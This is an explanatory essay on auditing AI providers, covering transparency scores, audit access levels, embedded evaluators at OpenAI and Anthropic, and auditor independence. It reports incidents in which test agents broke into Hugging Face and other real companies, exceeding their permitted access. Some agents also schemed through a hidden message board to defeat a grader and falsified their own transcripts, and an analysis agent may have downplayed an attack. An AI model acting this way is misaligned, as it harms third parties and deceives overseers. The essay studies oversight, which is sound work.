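The larger problem for a buyer worried about security is that the overall grade mostly measures other things. User privacy is one of 37 indicators. The index includes some evidence of performance, such as safety benchmarks, but also covers military use, whistleblowing and plans for avoiding human extinction. Those topics help little in deciding where to store medical records, though they are sensible things to ask an AI company about, and no scan or jailbreak test covers them. Google DeepMind ranked third, for instance, yet a few weeks later FAR.AI found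 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has a narrower aim, which makes it easier to interpret. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, data and practices. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

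The average score fell by 17 points in a year, but the researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them harder, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies had become more secretive. The drop in cooperation is clearer evidence, since only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that looked for anything they had missed.

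A high transparency score means that a company has explained its practices, which may be good or bad. Suppose one provider discloses that it keeps chats for five years and lets hundreds of employees read them, while another deletes them after 30 days and discloses nothing. The first would earn a higher transparency score even though the second would better protect a patient's privacy. The researchers who assign the scores also don't inspect a company's storage, so a false statement could earn the same credit as a true one.

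Disclosure is still worth rewarding, because others can check a specific public statement. A regulator can compare a published retention period with the provider's records, and an auditor can add it to the commitments that a SOC 2 report covers. Such checks seem hardest for training data, where companies have scored poorly in all three editions of the index.

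## What does access inside the company add?

A reader of a scorecard has to take most of a company's statements on trust. An assessor inside the company can check those statements against its records and run tests that no customer could. Casper and colleagues argued for this kind of access in 2024, when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models had worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs.

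### What each kind of access lets an auditor find

A language model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones might cause failures. Guessing works badly when failures are rare. Suppose somebody tampered with a model during training so that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular ten-digit code. A tester who tried a million random codes would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

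With gray-box access, a tester sees more than the final reply, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Suppose two attacks both end in a refusal, but one of them raised the probability of a compliant answer from 0.1% to 20%. A tester with only black-box access couldn't tell them apart, but one who can see the probabilities would know which attack came closer to working. The same probabilities also make membership inference possible.

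With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. Software can then use these calculations to improve an attack step by step instead of by trial and error. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, or retrain the model slightly (fine-tuning), which can bring out hidden abilities.

A successful white-box attack indicates what someone who stole the model's weights could do. It doesn't prove that a customer could do the same, because customers of a closed model don't have the weights. White-box tests are most reassuring when the attack fails, because an attacker who knows less about the model would probably have a harder time.

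Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, lets an auditor trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it and choose tests that target known weak points. It can also reveal bad reasoning that jailbreaks and scans would miss. In METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little risk through automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and earlier findings that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

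While lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim has some merit for source code alone, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and auditors can learn little about what the model will say from the program that runs them. But this doesn't justify withholding the weights, the training records or the results of internal tests.

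### Protecting the company's secrets

The main objection to deeper access is that it gives secrets more ways to leak. Every extra person who can reach a model's weights is another target for spies and criminals. Providers also worry about exposing their methods. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. According to one of its sources, the information companies most want to protect can be what an assessor needs to judge a model's risks.

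Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguard is "de facto white-box" access. The auditor sends a program to the provider, which runs it on its own machines and returns the results. The auditor can attack, study and fine-tune the model but can't copy its weights. The physical safeguard is a secure room on the provider's premises, and the legal ones follow the confidentiality rules that other industries use for audits.

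Brundage and colleagues add that a provider could show its most sensitive documents to only a few members of the audit team, or use AI to summarise material it can't hand over. The public could then read a redacted report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full version. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. Assessors take precautions too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest keeping information from most of METR's own staff.

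These safeguards protect weights better than ideas. A provider can stop an auditor from taking a file as large as the weights, but it can't make the auditor forget a new training method. Some of the safeguards also weaken the audit. An auditor who relies on the provider's AI to summarise a document has to trust the summary, and readers have to take a finding on the auditor's word if the provider redacts the evidence for it.

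### How an accurate audit can mislead

Even an auditor with good access can examine one part of a company correctly and draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking riskier ones. Providers run many models, including unfinished versions, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In a case from July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so even a fully accurate audit of ChatGPT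 could have missed it.

Configuration drift makes a correct result go out of date. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot in March and the provider lets it browse the web in April. The weights haven't changed, but the chatbot can now read pages that contain prompt injections, so the March result no longer describes what customers use. Loosening a filter or changing which model handles which request can have a similar effect.

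Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to be isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the store wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began using it to exchange messages. An auditor who checked that one agent was isolated, and then that the store supplied software properly, might have passed both.

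The fourth error, boundary mismatch, occurs when a provider protects its product much better than its secrets. It might protect its developer interface with strict logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but keep the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. An external rating could give that provider an A, even though a thief who copied the weights would bypass the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and suspect there are many similar cases the public doesn't know about.

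### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how many of these errors an audit could have ruled out. The readiness column gives their January 2026 estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Taken on trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its API, with reasoning and token probabilities visible and filters that the auditor can switch off; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | Achievable now |
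| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records, samples of logs and training data | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, checking that the tested model is the deployed one, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
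| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring, accounting for the use of computing power, reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware and short-notice visits to facilities | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, hardware testing | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

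A level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not how well the company did, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a provider's safeguards are terrible. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. The highest level is meant for situations such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

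The level of the audit would determine how thoroughly an auditor could check the invented provider's promise to delete chats after 30 days. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the deletion policy and ask the responsible manager whether the company follows it. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the policy with internal records and a sample of logs, and would probably discover if staff routinely ignored it. At AAL-3, the auditor could look in any database, including one that the company hadn't mentioned.

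Better assurance costs more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work and would benefit if demand for it grew.

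They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, among the first AAL-1 audits, along with the outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model. METR's *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) shows how limited such reviews can be. OpenAI had tried to find out whether a malicious person could fine-tune the model to become dangerous, and METR checked the method. METR made 17 recommendations within an intentionally narrow scope. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary.

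### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face gave outside assessors a chance to examine a serious incident from inside OpenAI. Until then, the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On August 5 it told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face could study the damage to its own servers, but it presumably couldn't read the agents' reasoning.

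OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

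METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into programs and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking in. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

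The agents therefore seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers as the first reports had said. Storing the answers more securely would not have removed their main reason for attacking, because they already had a way to produce the answers.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, although all those it saw were small in scale. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that the team saw no successful change to the transcripts' original source. This was reassuring, but future investigators may also have to depend on records that the agents they are investigating tried to alter.

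The volume of evidence was the biggest practical problem. To read all 1,300 transcripts on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, and every one was extremely long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

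Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and, by Greenblatt's estimate, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Commenters on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed to a footnote about a failure in this analysis. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a misleading description. The analysis agent that read the transcript didn't make clear that the change was malicious, and a second one suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR had no specific evidence that either was deliberately covering for the attacker, but an overly lenient reviewer can do similar damage by accident. The investigators also couldn't question the prototype that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

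OpenAI's restrictions on the scope left large gaps. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13. The scope excluded both, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

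OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its findings.

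The investigators corrected the public account of the motive and published details that embarrassed OpenAI, so one LessWrong commenter went too far in arguing that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation can redact it and withhold access next time. OpenAI's own report included almost none of the agents' reasoning, according to the LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. The commenter's criticism is stronger for what the investigators didn't examine, and their report is not evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate.

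The investigation doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale because it examined an incident rather than a system's general safety. AAL-1 seems the closest level. The raw transcripts were better evidence than AAL-1 usually requires, but the investigation was brief and OpenAI chose most of the material.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An investigation of a single week can neither confirm nor refute this.

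### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works within a provider with access to its internal systems. OpenAI tried this arrangement from July 21 to August 11, 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises.

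The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers weren't free to disclose what it had removed. The results describe the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so they were subject to configuration drift from the start.

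On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of a larger programme. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes many of the terms, which differ considerably.

Apollo Research will place six researchers inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code and data, training results with the available reasoning, and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

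The rules about interviews are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring tool for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently, for instance from logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because readers would at least know that something was missing.

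METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It gets versions of the model from different points in the run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring.

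Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after the main stage of training. It will see the tests, their results and safety documents, and can speak to approved researchers. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

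Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internal activity and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well examine the models' internals more closely than the other three do, but by Brundage and colleagues' definition it isn't conducting an audit unless it also verifies OpenAI's claims or checks the company's practices against a standard.

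Critics compared these terms with the September promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

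Critics objected to the scope of the assessments as much as to the access. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, noted that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

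OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its key safety claims.

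The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, since an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to each colleague. But narrow access can still be enough to answer a narrow question. Apollo may not need to read anyone's Slack messages to establish whether one training run rewarded deception. Its access is much less suited to discovering a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement, because one of the likelier ways to hear about such a problem is a chance remark by an employee who isn't on the approved list.

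### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on October 15, 2026, are more generous. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk.

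METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe the nature of a redaction and publicly dispute it, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer had no such right.

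METR is the only assessor with these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but will see less than METR does. A press release about "independent evaluators at Anthropic" could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

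Anthropic compares the programme to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point, since three people reviewing a week of agent activity had to leave much of the reading to unreliable software. Anthropic also chose METR and gave it access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

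METR's access at Anthropic could support an AAL-2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It covers the company's practices as well as its models, and lets METR gather its own evidence instead of relying on Anthropic's statements. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires several accredited auditors with the authority to examine any system, and Anthropic has put model architecture off limits. Apollo's work at OpenAI has some of the depth of AAL-2 but covers only four claims about subversion. Transluce's six-week study and METR's study of a single training run both look like AAL-1, although the training records in METR's study go deeper than that level normally requires.

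Neither programme is likely to establish whether a provider deletes users' chats. None of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to examine this, and METR can't access customer data at Anthropic. METR might be able to read the code that deletes chats, but it couldn't search storage for chats that should have been deleted. A patient who wants to know what happened to her questions would still learn more from a Type II SOC 2 report that covers deletion.

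## Who checks the assessors?

A SOC 2 report or an embedded assessor's findings are only as reliable as the people who produce them. Those people may depend on the company they are assessing or lack some of the necessary skills. Some of their tests also caused harm in 2026, when models under evaluation broke into the systems of uninvolved companies.

### Depending on the company under review

Under the "auditee pays" model, a provider chooses and pays its own assessor. SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates work this way. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the largest developers will also commission their own auditors for the audits that an Illinois law requires from 2028. This model can give assessors a reason to be lenient, since being strict can lose them the client to a rival and nobody may ever notice what they missed.

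In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) argues that competition between assessors would lower standards, rather than raise them as supporters of private verification expect, because developers could shop around for the most lenient assessor. The usual answer is that government should license assessors and remove the lenient ones. Weil replies that this requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and that a government with such a body would have much less reason to outsource the work. His reply seems a little too strong, since rechecking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than auditing every provider.

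Firms that sell security products, such as Cisco, F5 and Wiz, have the opposite bias, because they stand to gain when their findings alarm people. Readers can partly correct for both biases by giving more weight to results that go against the assessor's interest, such as a paid auditor's criticism of a client or Wiz's report that a company had no leaks.

This is harder with a firm like Irregular, which tests unreleased models for leading providers and also develops defences. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* praises the firm for "embedding directly" with the companies whose models it tests. Sequoia, an investor in Irregular, presents this closeness as a commercial strength, but a buyer who wants an independent opinion might see it as a weakness.

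An assessor can also depend on a provider without taking its money. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack unpaid, but still worried about discouraging future invitations. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls giving auditors desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to befriend employees at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them.

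Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. His two points conflict, since an auditor who talks to the engineers every day learns the most but is also the most likely to befriend them. Rotating the assessors would help, but each new team would have to learn the company from scratch.

A provider that pays for an assessment can also get a good result from an honest assessor by choosing what is assessed. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broad endorsement. An assessor might confirm, for example, that the invented provider deletes chats from its main database after 30 days. If the provider then advertises "independently assessed data deletion", few customers will ask about the backups. Desai wants assessors to state what they excluded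 and to disclose their commercial relationships before the work begins. She also says a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is judging.

### What Enron and Wirecard changed

Financial auditing has used the same payment model for much longer. The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from consulting and other work.

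Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required lead partners to rotate off a client after five years. It gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of managers, though the audited company still pays the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects a selection of their work and can fine them.

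These rules removed much of the temptation to go easy on an audit to win consulting work, but they did not make every audit sound. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not collected enough evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

The overseer, the PCAOB, had problems too. Some of its employees and recent ex-employees helped KPMG staff obtain confidential lists of audits due for inspection. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for using the lists to improve old audit files before the inspectors arrived.

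Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. European rules already restricted what auditors could sell to their clients and how long they could audit the same company. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. For more than three years, it reportedly relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there.

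Germany then tightened limits on auditors' consulting work and on how long they can keep a client, and raised their liability. These reforms mostly address auditors' motives, whereas EY's most obvious failure was accepting second-hand evidence. An AI assessor would make the same mistake by accepting a provider's list of deleted chats without checking the storage itself.

### Other people who could pay

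One alternative is for every provider to pay into a pooled fund, which a separate body uses to pay the assessors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic has called for pooled funding, licensing, and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so it has reason to welcome Anthropic's position. A pool removes the direct payment, but providers can still pick lenient assessors if they are free to choose their own. In a stronger version, the separate body also assigns the assessors.

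The best evidence for combining random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

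The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Many firms can measure smoke from a chimney, but very few can investigate a large training run, so a body that assigned AI assessors at random would sometimes have to choose between a qualified team with ties to the provider and an independent but unqualified one.

Weil proposes that insurers pay for assessments. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose its own money. He points out that fire insurers backed the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and that American car insurers fund crash ratings.

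Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million. If an evaluation shows that the yearly chance of a full payout is 2%, not 1%, the insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $10 million. The insurer would spend $1 million on that evaluation, roughly the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. But it pays $500 million whether an accident costs that much or a trillion dollars, so it has no financial reason to study how far losses could exceed the policy limit.

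Weil accepts that insurance won't price the worst catastrophes. For those, he suggests continuing public oversight, requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and making all frontier developers share the cost when one causes a disaster. He also expects most precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment during tests, to reduce the larger risks.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that insurers currently have no trusted outside assessments they can use to judge catastrophic AI risk. Insurance is supposed to produce honest assessments, but insurers need some before they can set a sensible price. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, by charging more where they were unsure. That seems right for moderate losses, but a buyer would learn little about which provider is safer from a price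 that is high because the insurer is unsure.

A body like the PCAOB could work alongside any of these payment models. It would be most useful if it could repeat part of an assessment, as the second inspectors did in Gujarat, because an assessor's paperwork can look thorough even when the test was weak.

### Who is qualified?

No single body accredits all AI assessors. The existing schemes cover ISO certifiers, licensed accountants and AIUC's own auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in 2025, sets out the competence firms need to certify companies to ISO 42001. Neither the schemes nor this standard establish that a firm can find a jailbreak or notice that a model is hiding an ability. Non-profits such as METR do that kind of work without a comparable licence, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model.

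Desai divides the necessary skills between technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. An accountant might accept a 0% attack success rate without asking how many attacks the tester tried. A red-teamer might run excellent attacks but never ask for records showing that the tested model is the one customers use. Chiodo goes further and says that an audit team needs somebody to match every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role, but few organisations could afford such a team.

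Even skilled evaluators are still learning how to test models that react to the tester. Krywko describes a Transluce study in which researchers kept the task the same but changed who the model thought it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they thought worked at AI companies. A recognisable assessor might therefore see somewhat better behaviour than a stranger would.

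Desai argues for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited audits, so it would gain customers if buyers or governments required accreditation. Her recommendations on disclosure and independent review are easier to trust because they would bind Schellman as much as its rivals.

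Higher requirements can also exclude smaller developers and assessors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in September about capture and "regulatory moats". Capture means that the assessors or their overseers come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established companies because newcomers can't afford to comply. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 or more is a trivial expense for OpenAI but could strain a start-up. Desai also worries that expensive assurance would exclude smaller developers. Costly accreditation could likewise exclude small assessors, such as a university team.

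The CDT paper, which Bogen co-wrote, adds that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Bogen, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, says outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless other tools back them up. An accurate report of a serious flaw does little for users if the provider can ignore it.

### Tests that reached real companies

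Cybersecurity tests can be dangerous because testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards and tell it to break into something. Irregular, which is based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated companies for these tests and has the model search them for a hidden piece of data.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, all involving environments built by Irregular. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

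In the first incident, Irregular's invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

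Other providers had used the same tests. OpenAI says that Irregular notified it on July 29, and Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched an invented target. On August 5, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports Irregular's reply that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that no model had escaped from a sealed environment.

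Google said nothing in public until the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) explains that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details it found online in the other two. Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time, so its safety checks had worked and it had no need to announce the incidents. It did inform the three companies, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

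Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to one scenario, in which its engineers failed to notice that their invented name belonged to a real domain. But Anthropic says that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The name clash explains only the first, while the open internet connection contributed to all three, including the malicious software and the mass scan. Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems. Its customers are the AI companies, so this statement doesn't cover the businesses that the models attacked.

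Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But it typically runs thousands of simulations before a release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

The parties also disagree about how much the models were to blame. Irregular said the name-clash incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, since the real site was poorly protected. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but withdrew that explanation in a later assessment, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Opus 4.7 attacked its target even after recognising that it was a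 real company.

When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one task, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reran the internal research model, which had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In most of the reruns, it continued the attack. Gemini's good behaviour in three cases may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in the next one.

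In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had been missed in the first search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR has an eight-week agreement to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Irregular disabled the faulty test and says that people now read more of the models' actions and that a team challenges its assumptions about containment. It also wants to recheck invented names before each run, because someone may have registered them as domains since the last check. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by August 31, Reuters reported. Testers who run such models without cyber safeguards must now first meet Anthropic's security requirements.

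Outsiders can't judge how well Irregular's changes work. The Record quotes a critic who complained that Irregular's post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no way to verify them. He said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no publication date.

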